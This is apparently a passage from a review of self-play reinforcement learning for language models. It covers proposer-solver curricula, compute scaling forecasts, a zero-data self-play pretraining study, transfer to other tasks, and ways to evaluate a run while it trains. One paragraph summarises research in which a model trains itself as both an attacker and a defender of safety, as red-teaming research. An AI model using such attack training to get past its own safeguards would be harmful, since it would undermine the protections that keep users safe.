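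The proposer can change which problems the solver practises, but the correct answer to a given problem stays the same. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the seekers' ramp climbing changed what the hiders should do in the same room.

This leaves little room for strategic dependence in proposer-solver training, but compositional dependence is still possible. A solver may need to learn simple algebra before it can solve problems that use it. In that case, a well-chosen fixed set of problems could provide much of the proposer's benefit, as the human-written MATH problems did in the SOAR experiments.

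Language games are closer to hide-and-seek. In Kuhn Poker, calling with a queen is profitable only against opponents who bluff often, so a model could learn to bluff before it learns to call. A simple test would be to prevent the opponent from bluffing and see whether the model still learns to call. The SPIRAL experiments tracked broader reasoning patterns instead.

### How far the analogy holds

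The argument for the analogy is that models have difficulty learning from rare successes. In SOAR, training directly on the target problems achieved little, but training on easier questions produced progress, and the most useful questions changed as the student improved. Minimo shows that such a process can start with almost no knowledge. The lack of a complete removal test for language models is not a fair reason to reject the analogy, because hide-and-seek lacks one too.

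But for most current systems, the evidence against close similarity is stronger. These systems start with many of the relevant skills, and in several of them, training only the solver produces most of the improvement. When researchers have compared different orders, as with eva's prompts, they have found little difference. Steady gains and sudden jumps in the score are both weak evidence about whether stages depend on each other, since ordinary reinforcement learning can produce either without an opponent.

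The analogy is most promising where two sides learn to attack and defend. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained one model in both roles. Its attacks stayed varied, whereas an attacker trained without a learning opponent settled into a few patterns. The next step would be to block a single defence, repeat the training with several seeds, and see which later attacks never appear.

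## Can the capabilities produced by self-play be predicted?

Researchers can often predict how far reinforcement learning will raise a model's score on problems like those it trains on, if the problems and the method stay the same. In self-play the problems keep changing, which makes this forecast less reliable. It is harder to predict whether an improvement will transfer to other tasks, or which skill will appear next and when. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining and ordinary reinforcement learning, because self-play researchers have rarely tested forecasts.

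### The score on the training problems

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, predict a model's score from the amount of computing used in training. Their curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). R(C) is the average share of correct answers on problems held out from the training data. R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

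Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B at 2. The curve predicts 36% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 45% after 2,000, 54% after 4,000 and 58% after 8,000. Doubling the compute again, to 16,000 GPU-hours, adds just over one point.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. A simpler power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise. Some other training methods became unstable partway through, which the curve cannot predict.

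Khatri and colleagues state the formula for a fixed model and fixed training data. A proposer-solver loop has no fixed training data, and the solver's score on the latest problems is a poor measure of its progress because the proposer keeps adjusting their difficulty. A fixed test solves that problem, but the formula's curve can only rise towards its ceiling, whereas a solver's score can also fall. R-Zero's score in the ten-round run peaked in the third round and then fell below its starting point, so a curve fitted to the first three rounds would not have predicted the collapse. The estimated ceilings for theorem proving avoid this difficulty because the target problems stayed the same and each one counted as permanently solved once the solver had proved it.

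Even with fixed data, a close fit to a curve with a ceiling does not show that the ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training on Qwen3-14B-Base: Khatri and colleagues' curve, which has a ceiling, and one without a ceiling that rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, a model that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one that practised mathematics and coding levelled off. The forecasts were accurate for mathematics at nearly twice the original compute, but less reliable for coding and planning.

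### Forecasts made during a plateau

A forecast made before a model begins to improve can be badly wrong. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Manufactoria, a puzzle in which the model writes a program that sorts robots by their coloured patterns. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. The researchers first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

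Two different curves could fit the results from such a plateau. One could have a ceiling of 0.5%, which the model has already reached, and the other a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at step 500 and a B of 25. On the second curve, the score is 0.4% at step 400, which a test with 100 problems cannot distinguish from 0.5%, but it rises to 99% by step 600. Anyone who chose the first curve because the score had been flat for hundreds of steps would conclude that the model could not learn the task.

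Measuring partial progress can help with prediction, but it could have been misleading in this experiment. When Sun and colleagues trained with only partial-credit rewards, the partial score levelled off after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 0.01%. Despite these poor results, this initial training made later success possible.

### Self-play that starts from nothing

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) does report a smooth curve. The experiment replaces pretraining itself with self-play. Two networks start with random parameters and train on no text, images or other natural data. The generator acts as the proposer by writing short computer programs, and the learner tries to predict what the programs print.

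Each round has three steps:

1. The generator writes programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. In principle, the language can express any computation, and every string of instructions runs without an error.
2. A computer runs the programs and records their output as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The round also includes some earlier programs and small variations on successful ones.
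3. The learner trains to predict each next byte, and the generator trains to write more useful programs.

Rewarding the generator for difficult output would not work, because random bytes are as difficult as possible and teach nothing. The reward instead measures whether a program's output would push the learner along the path it has already been following:

r = | g · P(θ_past − θ_now) |.

Here g is the gradient of the learner's prediction error on the output, θ_now is the learner's current parameters, and θ_past is its parameters halfway through the run so far. P scales each parameter by the size of the steps the training algorithm is currently taking. Suppose the learner has two parameters, P leaves both unchanged, and the learner has moved by (1, 0) since the halfway point. A program with a gradient of (−0.8, 0.3) earns 0.8, while one with a gradient of (0.1, −2) earns only 0.1, although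 its gradient is much larger. A program whose output the learner has already mastered also earns little, because it produces almost no gradient.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data, converted into bytes. They found that its loss, or prediction error, fell with computing according to

L(C) = E + K / C^α,

where E is a floor that more computing cannot remove and K is a constant. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor. The last column of the table converts it into the share of the remaining gap that ten times as much computing would close.

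| Test data | Exponent α | Gap closed by ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.113 | 23% |
| Web text | 0.123 | 25% |
| Small photographs | 0.145 | 28% |
| Melodies | 0.249 | 44% |
| Recorded speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 45% |
| DNA | 0.435 | 63% |

Many of these exponents are similar to or higher than those for models trained directly on the same kind of data. For text, earlier work found 0.048 to 0.099. But each exponent describes progress towards that method's own floor, and Cowsik and colleagues expect the floor to be higher without natural data, so a similar exponent does not make self-play as good as training on text. The exponents also depend on how the data is stored. The same photographs gave 0.145 with the bytes in one order and 0.066 in another.

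With a 1-million-parameter model, choosing programs adaptively gave a loss on web text of 5.34 bits per byte, compared with 7.75 for random programs and 8 for guessing every byte at random. By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared in a sample of 164 million random programs.

The experiment is small, with every model below 25 million parameters, and its curves are weaker evidence of predictability than Khatri and colleagues' forecast. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the curves to completed runs, using the best combination of model size, training time and number of averaged models for each amount of compute, so a single run need not follow them. They also chose training settings using the loss on web text and DNA, so natural data influenced the experiment even though the networks never trained on it.

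Cowsik and colleagues state that the method cannot teach "contingent information", meaning the facts of a particular world. They distinguish this from patterns common to many kinds of data, such as copying and repetition. A program can generate nested structures like those in grammar, but no amount of this kind of self-play will teach a model the capital of France, because such facts have to come from contact with the world.

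The common patterns made later learning faster. A 24.4-million-parameter network needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training when it started from the self-play model, compared with 588 million when it started from random parameters. By the end, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. These figures exclude the self-play training itself.

A smooth loss curve is also little help in predicting particular skills. The learner became able to reverse strings and add numbers from a few examples in its input, but the formula does not predict whether or when these skills would appear. It is also hard to tell in what order the generator's programs began to produce different sequences, because Cowsik and colleagues saved programs only every 256 rounds, and the Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic ones all first appear in the same saved batch.

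### Transfer to other tasks

Forecasts of loss are of limited use because loss does not reliably determine performance on specific tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of pretraining. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy or showed no trend. The pattern for a single task could also change with the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another.

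Forecasts can be more accurate when researchers keep the setup constant. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy directly from pretraining compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. On 12 benchmarks, their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. But they fitted the curves only to scores at least 5 points above chance, so the method can predict how an existing skill will improve but not when a missing one will appear.

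*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the best post-trained models can perform with a given amount of pretraining compute. The researchers used results from thousands of models to draw a boundary for each benchmark that should lie above 98% of the scores, then checked it against later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later scores below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%.

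The main exception was competition mathematics, where the boundary kept rising, from an estimated 3% to 94% over the period for a model with 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise attainable performance without extra pretraining. The boundaries are therefore of limited use for predicting the results of self-play, which is a relatively new recipe applied mostly to mathematics and code.

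These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Lourie and colleagues studied individual tasks and the effects of changing the setup, Krajewski and colleagues kept the setup nearly constant, and Zhang and colleagues described the best of many models. A boundary that holds for the best models does not predict where a particular run will end up. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. If the same is true of later training, a proposer that changes the data every round weakens the connection between loss and capability.

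Reinforcement learning experiments provide direct evidence that the choice of training problems affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Pass@1024 on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, rose in one run and fell in the other. Transfer also depended on the base model. Qwen and Gemma models trained on identical mathematics problems both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

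### Which skill comes next, and when

In their study of skill order in pretraining, Liu and colleagues also tested a way to predict how a model learns a task without evaluating the model on it during training. They held out one of their combined tasks at a time. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it answered, using only prompts it got right, and used these averages to measure how similar the tasks were.

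They then predicted the held-out task's accuracy at each point in training as a weighted sum of the accuracies on the other tasks:

â(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + … + wₙaₙ(t).

Here aᵢ(t) is the accuracy on task i at time t. The weights come from the similarities between tasks and do not change over time. For example, if two tasks have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and accuracies of 60% and 20%, the prediction is 48%.

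The average squared correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the models. A value of 1 would mean the two curves had exactly the same shape, though one could still be consistently higher than the other. The results leave out tasks on which accuracy barely changed, most of which the models never learned.

This method predicts the held-out task's score at each point in training from other tasks' scores at that same point, so it can fill in a missing curve but cannot yet forecast later scores. It also needs some correct answers to the held-out task to measure similarity, so it cannot make predictions about a skill that no available version of the model has.

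A self-generated curriculum would weaken the method further, because the fixed weights work only if similar tasks keep improving together. That is plausible in pretraining, where a model learns from a broad mix of text throughout, but a proposer can concentrate on one task and abandon another. Suppose a model represents algebra and number theory problems in similar ways. If the proposer drifts towards algebra, as happened in early runs of STP, algebra scores may rise while number theory scores stay flat, even though the old weights would predict a rise in both. Researchers could recalculate the weights as the curriculum changes, but they would need new test results.

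When a model will acquire a skill is harder to predict than the order in which it acquires skills. Liu and colleagues found that models acquire skills in a similar order but at quite different points in training. Correctly guessing the next skill may therefore do little to help predict how long it will take. Some skills also come as a surprise, as box surfing did in hide-and-seek.

### How to judge a model during training

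Forecasts can fail without warning, so developers need to keep measuring the model throughout a self-play run. The most direct way is to test separate skills at every checkpoint (a saved version of the model), using fixed problems that never enter training. If a benchmark covers 20 skills equally and only one improves, from 0% to 100%, the average rises by just 5 points. Separate scores show that jump, as well as any skills the model loses.

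Sampling many attempts at each problem can reveal a skill while the model still rarely succeeds. Checkpoint tests still miss skills that nobody thought to test and combinations of skills that are tested only separately.

In games, matches against earlier versions can show whether a model is still improving or has started to cycle, if the opponents come from many points in the run. Between equal players, the typical error in the win rate is about 5 percentage points over 100 games and 1 point over 2,500, so a 52% win rate is weak evidence of improvement unless it comes from thousands of games. The equivalent test for a proposer-solver loop is to give old and new solvers the same sets of problems from different rounds. Neither test will reveal a weakness that all the versions share, or show whether the improvement helps on other tasks.

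Audits of the proposed problems can explain why a score is falling. A person or a stronger model takes a random sample from each round and checks whether the problems make sense, whether their answers are correct and what subjects they cover. Such a check showed that a growing share of R-Zero's questions were invalid. An audit can also show that the model is about to practise something new.

A problem's subject does not determine what the solver learns from it. For example, Absolute Zero's practice on code improved its mathematics. Small audits can also miss rare problems. If 1% of the problems are of a worrying kind, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing none.

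Repeating the whole run with different random seeds shows how much of the result was luck. Cowsik and colleagues tried a version of their reward that looked back only one round instead of half the run. Two of the four runs ended with losses on web text of 6.4 and 6.5 bits per byte, and the other two with 10.6 and 11.1, which is worse than random guessing. The average, about 8.7, is not close to any of them, so it is better to report each run separately.

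A few repeats can still miss an uncommon outcome. Something that happens in one run out of four has a 42% chance of not happening in any of three runs. Repeats also share any flaw in the base model, the reward or the tests. The largest runs may be too expensive to repeat. Khatri and colleagues repeated a smaller version of their method three times, but did the 100,000 GPU-hour run only once.
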